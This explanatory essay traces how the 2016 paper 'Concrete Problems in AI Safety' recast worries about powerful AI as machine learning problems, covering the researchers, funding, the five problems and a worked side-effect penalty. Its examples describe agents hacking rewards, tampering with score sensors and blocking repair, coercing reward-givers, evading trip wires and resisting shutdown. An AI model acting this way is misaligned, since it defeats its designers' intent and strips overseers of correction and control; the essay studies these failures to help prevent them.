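# Concrete near-term safety problems as a bridge from mainstream machine learning to long-term AI alignment

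## Two research communities and the idea of joining them, 2014 to early 2016

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm that nobody intended. Before 2016 much of the organised work on it concerned machines that did not yet exist, and few of the people doing it had built AI systems for a living. Then six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried another way into the subject. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five practical problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design of a machine learning system. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs improve through data and experience, without a programmer writing out every rule.)

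The strategy behind that list is a bet that researchers can use tractable problems in present-day machine learning to bring people and results to work on reducing catastrophic risk from far more capable AI. The bet was needed because, in 2014, few people both feared very powerful AI and built AI systems.

### The worriers and the builders

People worried about advanced AI gathered around a few small institutes. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose research relied more on mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than on machine learning. Each institute ran on roughly a million dollars a year. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the most detailed version of their argument, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*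 (2015) summarised it. A machine might pass quite fast from human-level ability to something far beyond it, and its intelligence would not guarantee humane goals. Almost any goal would give it reason to acquire resources and remove threats to itself, and humans are both a possible threat and a supply of usable atoms. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth, and then the rest of the universe, into paperclips. The disaster comes from the goal its owners gave it, which the AI understands and follows exactly as written.

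People in this group call such an outcome an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent loss. Catastrophic risk is broader and includes any very large harm.

Most people building AI found all this speculative. Early in 2015 Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In March 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported him making the same comparison on a conference stage. His objection was about method as well as timing, though the Mars line is usually remembered as a joke about timing. The danger was so distant, he said, that "I don't know how to productively work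 on that." This is a narrower objection than saying the risk is unreal. Giving him a problem he could work on productively would have answered half of it, but he also saw no path from the software of the day to a machine that turned on people.

Some AI developers also disagreed with him. Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company, DeepMind, to Google.

### The basic terms, with one vacuum cleaner

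*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) uses a small example from a standard AI textbook, which can be extended slightly to cover most of the vocabulary.

The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner has to define success as a quantity a computer can calculate, called the objective function. Suppose the designer picks the amount of dirt sucked up. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, receives a number called the reward after them, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. If the robot can empty its dust container onto the floor, its best strategy is to dump the dirt, collect it, and dump it again. The reward grows without limit while the floor stays filthy. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the written objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The designer should have rewarded a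 clean floor, which is much harder to measure.

Training data are the examples a system learns from, which here are the rooms where the robot practises. Test data are rooms the designer holds back to check whether the robot learned something general or only got used to its surroundings. If every room in both sets has a wooden floor, a perfect test score is little evidence of how the robot will handle thick carpet. A difference like this between training conditions and conditions of use is called a distribution shift, and a system that copes with one is called robust.

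Alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend, and long-term alignment means doing so for systems far more capable than today's. The vacuum cleaner and Bostrom's paperclip factory are both misaligned, but the vacuum cleaner is harmless because its owner can pick it up and switch it off, while the factory can prevent people from stopping it. It matters a great deal whether the factory's failure is the vacuum cleaner's failure on a larger scale or a different problem that looks similar.

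### First outlines, 2013 and 2014

In October 2013 MIRI held a long strategy discussion with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two young Stanford scientists, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published a list of the points on which they disagreed, and it makes odd reading now. Yudkowsky described an AI that someone has told to maximise the number of smiling faces and that therefore tiles the universe with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found that class of failure implausible. (Both went on to sign the 2016 paper, where problems that stem from a wrong objective function head the list.)

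Karnofsky and Amodei thought it would be relatively easy to recruit people to work on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description of a problem was enough, because academics know how to formalise one once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to solve 50 or even 80 per cent of a problem before it could hand the rest to anyone.

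Steinhardt discussed this further in January 2014 with Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) released in paraphrase. He said he would motivate safety by pointing to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to society's growing reliance on autonomous ones. He would show researchers a well-identified "next core difficulty" rather than appeal generally to long-term importance. Where possible, he would turn one very hard problem into a series of increasingly difficult ones, starting with present systems. Researchers would not need to accept MIRI's more unusual views first. Steinhardt did not accept all of them himself but still thought the problem was really important.

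This is already most of the bet, and the main objections to it came up in the same conversation. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar pitch called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", which some people disliked because they expected it to draw researchers into work that was "barely valuable at all". MIRI's workshops had also made him worry that people who treated its problems as interesting mathematics could spend all day on something conceptually close to the goal and produce nothing of use to it. Steinhardt himself said that useful work on the easier problems might have an entirely different character from useful work on the harder ones. Muehlhauser thought that would be common, because engineers can test a self-driving car, turn it off, adjust it and test it again, but may not get to repeat that cycle with an AI that improves itself past human level.

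### The letter and the priorities document

The two groups met in person in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015, at a conference hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a new Boston nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists sessions on labour markets and legal liability alongside one on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI might improve itself rapidly and repeatedly. Yudkowsky sat on that session's panel with Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind. The organisers kept journalists out and did not allow anyone to share a speaker's remarks without permission.

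An open letter followed within days. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. The total later passed 8,000. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in neural networks, signed, as did Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The letter's text, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

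The GiveWell reviewers admitted that they could not tell whether the people building AI now shared the worry, but argued that it hardly mattered. If the signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, then people well placed to examine the risk were failing to do so, which was also a reason to invest. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because inattention among experts is evidence that a question is neglected, but not evidence about whether the danger is real.

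The letter came with a longer research agenda by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote that standard textbook, with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. They divided it into short-term and long-term parts, with the same four technical headings in each.

| Heading | Short-term part | Long-term part |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system have the properties its designers specified? | Mathematically checked operating-system kernels; proofs about systems that learn | Proofs about systems that modify themselves, perhaps many times over |
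| Validity: did the designers specify the right properties? | The vacuum cleaner that dumps and re-collects its dirt | Very capable agents that manipulate their own reward signal |
| Security: can outsiders tamper with it? | Software bugs; attacks on AI in critical roles | "Containers" for AI systems that may behave badly |
| Control: can people step in once it is running? | Passing the wheel between an automated car and its driver | Systems that do not resist shutdown or a change of purpose |

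In their discussion of validity, Russell and colleagues explain how a system can go wrong even after its makers have proved it correct. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". Even if the proof is flawless, the result can be bad because $\phi$ is false in the real world, as in the carpet example, or because $\psi$ is not what anybody wanted, as in the dirt-count example. Further proofs can't remove the second danger, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check $\psi$ against.

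Russell and colleagues justified the long-term column by analogy with home insurance: a modest premium makes sense if the chance of fire is non-negligible, and few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of human-level AI was negligible. The near-term and long-term problems in each row of the table match well, but a researcher could spend a career on handing over control of a car and never study how to shut down an AI system. Russell and colleagues put both versions of each problem in one document but said little about how work on one would lead to the other.

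### Steinhardt's argument

In June, Steinhardt (2015) tried to provide that route in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. Writing as a doctoral student for other researchers, he separated the question of whether AI deserves the engineering care that people give to bridges from the question of whether it deserves precautions beyond that. The public debate tended to conflate the two.

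Steinhardt immediately answered yes to the first question. Machine learning models are opaque because they have hundreds of thousands of parameters (few by later standards), so nobody can easily see how they reach a prediction. They are monolithic, so a change to any part can alter everything. They are also fragile under distribution shift. His example is a program for identifying names in text, which Daumé and Marcu found to be 92 per cent accurate on one dataset and 58 per cent accurate on another that looked much the same. Engineers also have few practical conditions they can use to predict when a model will work in a new setting. He expected colleagues to agree with all of this. His point was that little effort went into fixing these problems compared with making systems more capable.

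He tentatively answered yes to the second question, counting only harm to a large fraction of the world's population. He listed five ways this could happen: cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, opaque systems in charge of governments or economies, and "mis-optimization", where a powerful AI pursues too narrow a goal. He thought each was unlikely but not implausible, that together they might add up to a large risk, and that having so many such scenarios might point to an underlying principle that makes AI dangerous. The point about combined risk is sound, but an underlying principle is harder to find, since autonomous weapons and mass unemployment have little in common beyond the technology behind them.

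Steinhardt then explains why AI should be harder to control than a bridge. An AI agent has a vast range of possible actions, and its abilities may change too fast for trial and error. It also works in an open-ended domain, whereas a bridge has a few well-understood functions. His last and best reason is that existing methods make it easy for an AI to acquire knowledge but hard for it to acquire values, an asymmetry he thinks is permanent. Experience tends to improve a system's abilities but not its goals, because wrong predictions help correct false beliefs about the world, while a system with a wrong goal may never get evidence that the goal is wrong.

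From there he moved to work that people could begin at once:

- learning values from people, so that programmers need not write them in by hand
- learning from weak or indirect evidence, because human behaviour is a poor record of human values
- finding ways to specify formally what a system should do, and to verify that it does it
- making an AI's reasoning transparent
- studying particular risks and planning for them

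Progress on these, he wrote, would make advanced AI safer and in many cases would bring side benefits in the short term.

The essay connects the two communities without requiring either to adopt the other's views, and people from both read drafts, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Paul Christiano, another of the 2016 authors. But the asymmetry between knowledge and values is a reason to doubt that all near-term safety work will carry over to long-term alignment. When a name-finding program stops failing on unfamiliar text, it has become better at a knowledge task, but its designers are no closer to giving a powerful system the right goal. Value learning addresses the asymmetry directly. Plain robustness addresses it only partly, though it was much easier to interest a machine learning department in robustness in 2015.

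### Money, and a funder's reasons

Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. Its first call for proposals drew about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. On 1 July 2015, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million over three years. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, provided $1,186,000 of that. In *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff put the average project at around $60,000 a year, less than they would have expected one graduate student to cost.

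Open Philanthropy mattered more because it was becoming a funder than because of this one grant. Amodei and Steinhardt were its scientific advisers on AI. In spring 2015, they and Chris Olah, later Amodei's co-author on the 2016 paper, briefed Karnofsky on machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* lists Amodei as a research scientist at Baidu, where Ng worked.

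The organisation judged causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and tractability had long been its main doubt about AI risk. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained why this had changed. He now put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, at 10 per cent or more within 20 years. He had once believed that such AI would use methods so different from current ones that early technical work would be wasted. The shorter timeline weakened this argument, as did conversations about open technical problems.

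His sample problem came from DeepMind's Atari player, a reinforcement learning system whose reward is the game score. A much more capable successor with access to the world outside the game could earn the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the score and then keeping people from repairing it. It might show no sign of this in testing, because only a sufficiently clever system could find the strategy.

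Karnofsky thought that work on such problems could help in several ways. Solutions might reduce the risk from later systems directly or be a step toward solutions that would. Research might clarify which properties are desirable in any system. It might also build up the community of people who would face the real problem when it came, which would be hard to do "in the absence of concrete technical challenges".

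There was some evidence that AI researchers were willing to join. Karnofsky's team asked 35 of them for a conversation, got 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than expected. But a few prominent researchers whom the team considered likely sceptics had declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had never given the subject much time. There was less evidence that near-term results would help later. In August 2015 the GiveWell reviewers called it "intuitively plausible" that success on the research agendas would lower the risk, and named Amodei and Steinhardt as the advisers who shared this intuition. Both men were about to try the approach themselves. Karnofsky listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations.

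### The bet as an argument, and four tests of it

Put together, the reasoning has four premises, and each comes with a question that later evidence can settle, at least in part.

1. Dangerous failures of very capable AI have small versions in present systems, and lessons from the small versions will last. The *transfer test*: do results on present systems carry over to much more capable ones?
2. Machine learning researchers will take up the small versions for their technical interest, with no need to believe anything about superintelligence. The *recruitment test*: did the framing bring in researchers who would not otherwise have worked on safety?
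3. Once they have arrived, they will go on choosing problems that bear on catastrophe. The *direction test*: did the people and papers stay aimed at catastrophic risk, or drift to ordinary reliability?
4. Companies and universities would not have produced the same work for their own reasons. The *additionality test*: would the work have happened anyway?

The bet can partly succeed even if early results turn out to be useless for later systems, because the recruits may still be in the field and better informed. This is the community-building benefit that Karnofsky described. A few results may also hold even if the recruits leave. Transfer to later systems is a demanding standard, though. Taylor et al. (2016), writing for MIRI, would rule out any solution that depends on a system failing to think of a particular strategy, which excludes a vacuum cleaner that behaves well only because it has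 not yet discovered the dumping trick.

The qualities that attract researchers to safety work can also make it more likely that the work would be done anyway. The blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, reports Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also has substantial value for solving problems today, and that people can do it the way they do any other machine learning. That is an excellent recruiting pitch, but a company might well pay for such research without any prompting. Steinhardt could reply in 2015 that hardly anyone was paying for it, though this reply gets weaker as more products come to depend on the technology.

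Suppose a computer vision group that has never considered AI risk wins a safety grant to make a pedestrian detector work in snow. The project passes the recruitment test because the group is new to safety. It fails on additionality because carmakers want the same detector and would have funded it. If the group moves on to fog and then to heavy rain, the project also fails on direction, even though the papers are good. It is a separate question whether anything in the method would help with a system that plans and acts for itself.

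Eight of the 37 grants made in 2015 went to people or organisations within effective altruism, a charitable movement to which many of the people worried about long-term AI risk belonged. Open Philanthropy judged these recipients somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects without the money. They were almost certainly committed to the cause already, so their grants recruited nobody to it. Nine other projects looked promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants, though Dewey, who by then ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, had little confidence in this sorting because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. By April 2017 the staff had also become more concerned about proposals that nominally addressed safety while the researchers carried on with what they would have done anyway. The grantees had by then produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops,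 but these figures do not show whether researchers had changed their work or only how they described it in grant applications.

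## The 2016 paper: restating worries about powerful AI as machine learning problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, relies heavily on the word "accident", a familiar one to engineers, to restate worries about powerful AI as machine learning problems. Amodei and colleagues use the word even where the designer had only a loose idea of the task. Their definition sets no upper limit on the harm, so it covers both a wet mop in an electrical socket and Bostrom's paperclip factory.

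The definition excludes harm that someone intends. An attacker fooling a face recognition program is a security problem, and a criminal training a program to break into websites is abuse. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists both as related topics, along with privacy, fairness, transparency and policy, but discusses them only briefly.

### Three places where a design goes wrong

The authors sort accidents by the point at which the design failed.

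Sometimes the designer specifies the wrong objective function. Better training can't fix that, because such a system does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, or can at least ask a person to judge the result, but each check takes too much time or money to do often. The system then has to generalize from a few checked examples, and may do so badly.

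In other cases the objective is right, but the system behaves badly because its beliefs about the world are wrong. It may have learned from too little data, from badly chosen data, or with a model too simple for the job.

These terms are standard in machine learning courses. They apply no matter how capable the system is, and a graduate student could use them to look for the fault in a program that does not work as intended.

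### Five problems and an office-cleaning robot

The paper's five problems fall under those headings, and a fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates each one. A chart in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), published a month later, matches the problems with topics that people worried about superintelligence were already studying. Some of the matches are much closer than others.

*Negative side effects* come from a wrong objective. The cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that route is quicker and its reward covers only the cleaning. Amodei and colleagues cite an earlier discussion of the problem by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), which opens with a runaway paperclip maximiser like Bostrom's. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) pursued the same idea of a powerful AI that would not change the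 world extensively even if someone gave it a dangerous goal. The 2016 paper uses a room as its setting instead of the whole world, and connects the problem to transfer learning, the study of how to reuse what a system learned on one task in another. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so a program might learn to avoid this in one job and apply what it learned to the other.

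*Reward hacking* also comes from a wrong objective. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can switch off its cameras. Karnofsky's Atari example describes the older form of this worry, known as "wireheading", and most earlier work on it was theoretical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* puts it alongside cases that engineers already knew. An advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which brings them more clicks, so a brief burst of popularity turns into permanent dominance. An evolutionary program set to design a circuit that keeps time produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

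*Scalable oversight* deals with objectives that take too much time or effort to check often. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside a stray phone. It can ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't keep asking all day. The problem connects naturally to research on semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

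The older worry about oversight is more severe than the 2016 restatement of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth* asks how people will control machines that they cannot understand or evaluate. Paul Christiano, one of the 2016 authors, gave an example in Arbital's *Scalable AI control*. If an AI is a world-class party planner and its reward comes from the user, it will have to produce a plan that looks good to the user, which may not be a good plan. In the 2016 version, a correct judgement is always available but takes time to get, such as how happy a user would be after spending a few hours examining the robot's work. A few more hours might not help the user judge the party plan. A method that makes the most of scarce human judgement could therefore fully solve the restated problem and leave much of the original one unsolved.

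*Safe exploration* concerns harm that a system does while it is learning. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but not putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. This was arguably the most studied of the five problems, and engineers already had workable tricks for it, such as programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such tricks work when designers can list the dangers in advance, but an agent that runs a power grid faces far too many to list. MIRI's chart shows no counterpart for this problem. The nearest older worry is Steinhardt's, that an AI's abilities might change too fast for trial and error.

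*Distribution shift* is the other learning problem. For example, the robot uses harsh chemicals in an office because it found them useful on a factory floor, or tries to wash an office pet with soap the first time it meets one. Amodei and colleagues want a system in new conditions to perform well often and to recognise when it is performing badly. Recognising poor performance matters because a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings will misread noisy ones and be highly confident in its mistakes.

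Statisticians had worked for years on the problem of training data that differs from the data a system meets in use. Write $p_0$ for the distribution of the training data and $p^*$ for the distribution in use. One common approach assumes that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same, so that $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$. Researchers can give each training example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. If an input is 50 times as common in use as it was in training, each of its training examples counts 50 times. The method breaks down when the two distributions are far apart, because a few examples get enormous weights. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also objects that nobody can test the assumption, so a system that relies on it may fail without warning.

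MIRI matched distribution shift with its own topic of spotting ambiguous cases. Its example was a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has to decide whether the cat is food. That decision depends on what people value as well as on recognizing unfamiliar data. A better method for handling noisy speech might help the robot notice that cats are a new kind of case, but it would not help the robot work out what its owner wants done about them.

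*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges that its five problems had received uneven attention. Safe exploration and distribution shift already had a sizeable literature, which the paper mostly reviews. Side effects and reward hacking had little, and scalable oversight not much more, so for these three the paper tries to define the problem and offers ideas that it calls preliminary. The two problems with a large existing audience have the weakest ties to stories like Bostrom's. This is awkward for the direction test, since a newcomer looking for familiar methods and plenty of papers to cite would naturally start with those two.

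"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also defends side effects and reward hacking as research topics, against the possible objection that a bad objective is one designer's mistake and the remedy is to hire a better designer. It argues that these mistakes have general causes. One is that a cleaning robot can judge the state of an office only through imperfect sensors. Another is that a measure that tracks success in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a system pushes hard on it (economists call this Goodhart's law). For example, an office that uses a lot of bleach is usually clean, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. If such causes recur across tasks, there may be a general remedy for researchers to look for. This is a good argument, and it was probably the most important one for anybody hoping to get a paper on the subject past reviewers.

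### The box, the vase and the chair

The discussion of side effects shows how a large worry about AI can be restated as a machine learning problem. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that may knock over a vase while moving a box, and they suggest two ways of penalising such damage. The numbers and the chair below are not from the paper and are added for illustration.

A robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point for each step. The straight path takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, for a total of 6 points. A detour around the vase takes 6 steps, for a total of 4 points, so the robot takes the straight path and breaks the vase.

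The designer could add a fine for breaking vases, but the room also has sockets, walls and other things to damage, and nobody can list them all. It is more general to penalise change itself. Let $s_0$ be the state of the room at the start and $s_T$ its state at the end, and let the distance $d(s_T, s_0)$ be the number of objects that differ between the two. The robot now maximises

$$\text{points} - \lambda \, d(s_T, s_0),$$

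where $\lambda$ is the price of one change. Set $\lambda = 3$. On the straight path both the box and the vase have changed, so the total is $6 - 6 = 0$. On the detour only the box has changed, so the total is $4 - 3 = 1$. Standing still earns 0. The detour wins, and nobody had to mention vases.

The penalty $\lambda$ needs to be set with some care. If it is below 2, the robot still does better by breaking the vase. If it is above 4, the robot does best by never touching the box, because moving the box also counts as a change.

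Suppose a colleague carries a chair into the room while the robot is at work. The room now differs from $s_0$ in one more way, and the penalty is the same whoever caused the difference. If the robot can take the chair out again in 2 steps, it loses 2 points for the steps but avoids a 3-point penalty, so it delivers the box and then removes the chair. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" raises this objection to the simple penalty, noting that the agent will resist every other source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. This would be a nuisance in an office, but a much more capable agent with the same objective would have a reason to stop people from altering anything at all, which is close to the kind of disaster the penalty was meant to prevent.

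*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fixes this by comparing the actual room with the room as it would have been under a passive policy, $\pi_{\text{null}}$, in which the robot just stands in place, and measuring the distance between the two. The chair arrives in both versions, so its arrival no longer counts against the robot, but removing it does.

| What the robot does after the chair arrives | Points | With penalty against the initial state | With penalty against the passive baseline |
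|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the vase, leaves the chair | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| Takes the detour, leaves the chair | 4 | −2 | **1** |
| Takes the detour, then removes the chair | 2 | **−1** | −4 |
| Stands still | 0 | −3 | 0 |

This fix also has flaws, some of which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists. Doing nothing is not always passive. For example, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The paper suggests using a policy that people already know to be safe, if slow, as the baseline and improving from there. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can be described as either constantly changing or constant.

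The illustration hides the same difficulty, because somebody had to decide that a broken vase and a misplaced chair each count as one change, and that dust, noise and warmth count as none. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) identified the meaning of "low impact" as a key challenge. Five years later, on the podcast AXRP (2021), she said that a useful impact measure probably can't be neutral about human values. So a designer who works on side effects to avoid spelling out what people value still has to spell out some of it. This is mildly encouraging for the transfer test, because the small problem contains a real part of the large one, though it also makes the small problem harder than some may have hoped.

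"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising an agent's influence as well as the damage it does, since even a careful robot should perhaps not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Researchers already had a measure of influence called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that an agent's possible actions could carry about its future state. They usually trained agents to increase empowerment, whereas the paper suggests reducing it. The paper also shows why simply penalising empowerment fails. A button that cuts power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment because it has two settings, while a bystander who writes down everything the agent does pushes empowerment to its maximum. The agent might even smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it later.

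### How the paper handles superintelligence

The paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among its 170 references but discusses superintelligence in only a few sentences. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues observe that much of the public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. They think "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation.

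This claim is about how to hold a useful discussion, and it leaves open whether the scenarios are realistic. People can therefore accept it whether they think superintelligence is absurd or fear it more than anything else.

Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" surveys related efforts and lists the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". It acknowledges that MIRI had studied some of the same issues at a "more philosophical level", and adds that neither institute had focused much on modern machine learning. The paper focuses on practical problems in present systems, and describes this work as likely to be "robustly useful" against many risks, both short-term and long-term. Its approach depends on that claim, which it does not defend there.

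"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" identifies three trends that should make accidents worse: more reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. Its conclusion calls the risk of larger accidents hard to gauge, but considers it prudent to develop an approach to safety that stays relevant as systems become more powerful. These are reasons to expect the problems to grow, but not to expect that a solution found in 2016 would still work on the larger versions.

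Jon Gauthier criticized this gap in *Conceptual issues in AI safety* (2018). In the 1890s New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses, and their manure threatened public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses and brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which work on manure could not have prepared anyone for. Gauthier argued that safety methods built around reinforcement learning and fixed tasks might become similarly irrelevant if AI came to work differently. Reinforcement learning is still central to the leading systems of 2026, so that change has not happened. But Gauthier was right that the case for early work depends on how long current methods last, and the 2016 paper contains no estimate of that.

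The older concerns do appear in the technical passages. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that when a person supplies the reward, an agent has an incentive "to coerce or harm them" to get it. It also proposes trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, but warns that a sufficiently capable agent might see through them and do less obvious harm elsewhere. Either remark could have come from Bostrom's book, but in the paper they are short technical caveats in lists of causes and remedies.

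The 2016 paper's restraint looks deliberate compared with what some of the same circle wrote elsewhere. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* of 2014 opens with machines that surpass the best human minds. Steinhardt had written openly of "global catastrophic" risks in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, which the 2016 paper names as an inspiration. Christiano had written in Arbital's *Scalable AI control* that the word "scalable" was probably more broadly acceptable than "the superintelligence control problem".

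The plainer wording made it easier for people who built AI to discuss the subject. In October, Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many of them had responded poorly to the focus on superintelligence, since existing systems were nowhere near it and had problems of their own. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) presented the paper as a remedy for discussion that had been "very hypothetical and speculative", though he admitted that the five problems were "minor issues today". Ng had complained that he had no way to work productively on the danger, and the paper offered five problems to start with.

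The wording also had drawbacks. Readers could not learn from the paper how bad the worst accident might be, how likely the authors thought it was, or which of the five problems mattered most for preventing it. By MIRI's account, the authors started with the long-term problems that best fitted present systems, because those were the easiest to connect to existing research. That is a sensible way to recruit people, but the problems easiest to connect are not necessarily the most important. MIRI's own list included the problem of keeping an AI from deceiving its operators or competing with people for resources. That problem is the core of Bostrom's argument, but MIRI's chart shows no counterpart to it among the five. Someone who took up the 2016 list for its technical interest could do excellent work on all of it without learning why some of its authors were worried.

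### Experiments to start on

In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), its announcement of the paper, OpenAI acknowledged that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. Amodei and colleagues answered this doubt by proposing experiments for each problem. Several go from easy to hard, much as Steinhardt had recommended in 2014.

The proposed experiments on scalable oversight start with training a program to balance a pole on a moving cart while showing it the reward in only 10 per cent of episodes, chosen at random. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicts that this will work. The next stage is an Atari game in which the program sees few direct rewards and has to rely on the score on the screen. A researcher can then make the game harder by letting the program alter the displayed score without altering the real one. The last stage uses robots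 that learn from rewards given directly by a person.

For side effects, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests a simple world with a block to move and many vases in the way. The vases change places every time, so the program can't just memorise a safe route. A penalty that works there should then be tested in messier, real surroundings and eventually on entirely new tasks. For safe exploration, the paper proposes a collection of small worlds with different kinds of trap, and a single program that can learn to avoid them all. For distribution shift, it proposes training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and having it report well-calibrated confidence on noisy and accented speech.

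For reward hacking, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes an experiment based on the "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to earn high reward. The paper suggests using simulated worlds where delusion boxes arise naturally, such as a physics simulation detailed enough for an agent to alter the light around itself. The aim is to develop an agent that pursues the real goal even when it could fool itself in this way.

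Most of this needed only an ordinary computer and some familiarity with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that some of the problems were already being added to Gym, its public collection of reinforcement learning environments, where any student could try them.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also argues, as a selling point, that progress on oversight would probably help reinforcement learning regardless of safety, and that a speech recogniser with well-calibrated confidence levels would have obvious practical value. These benefits count against both projects on the additionality test, since companies that sell speech recognisers had their own reasons to improve them. The delusion box, which tests whether an agent will tamper with its own sensory input, is the experiment least likely to have found a sponsor without the paper, because very few companies in 2016 were probably losing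 money to that problem.

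## Who signed the paper, and how two audiences received it, 2016 to 2018

Many machine learning researchers who opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would have looked at the six names on it before reading its examples. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's research group for neural networks. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley.

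In a talk soon after publication, Amodei said that he and his co-authors had become interested in safety through their experience with deep neural networks, which were getting very powerful but were opaque and could behave unpredictably. This is probably true but incomplete, because Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky about superintelligent machines in 2013, and Christiano had written about how to control such machines.

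### The acknowledgements and the money

Amodei and colleagues thank 29 people, drawn from both of the communities the paper aimed to connect. Shane Legg of DeepMind, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and Peter Norvig of Google, Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, gave detailed feedback. Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, took part in discussions, as did Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. Some of the 29 may have disliked the draft, but a sceptic at Google or OpenAI could see that senior colleagues had at least thought the subject worth their time.

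The acknowledgements also list a Future of Life Institute grant from the 2015 programme, which supported Christiano. He did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor, partly for OpenAI. The grant helped fund the paper but did not draw anyone new to the subject, since Christiano was already committed to it.

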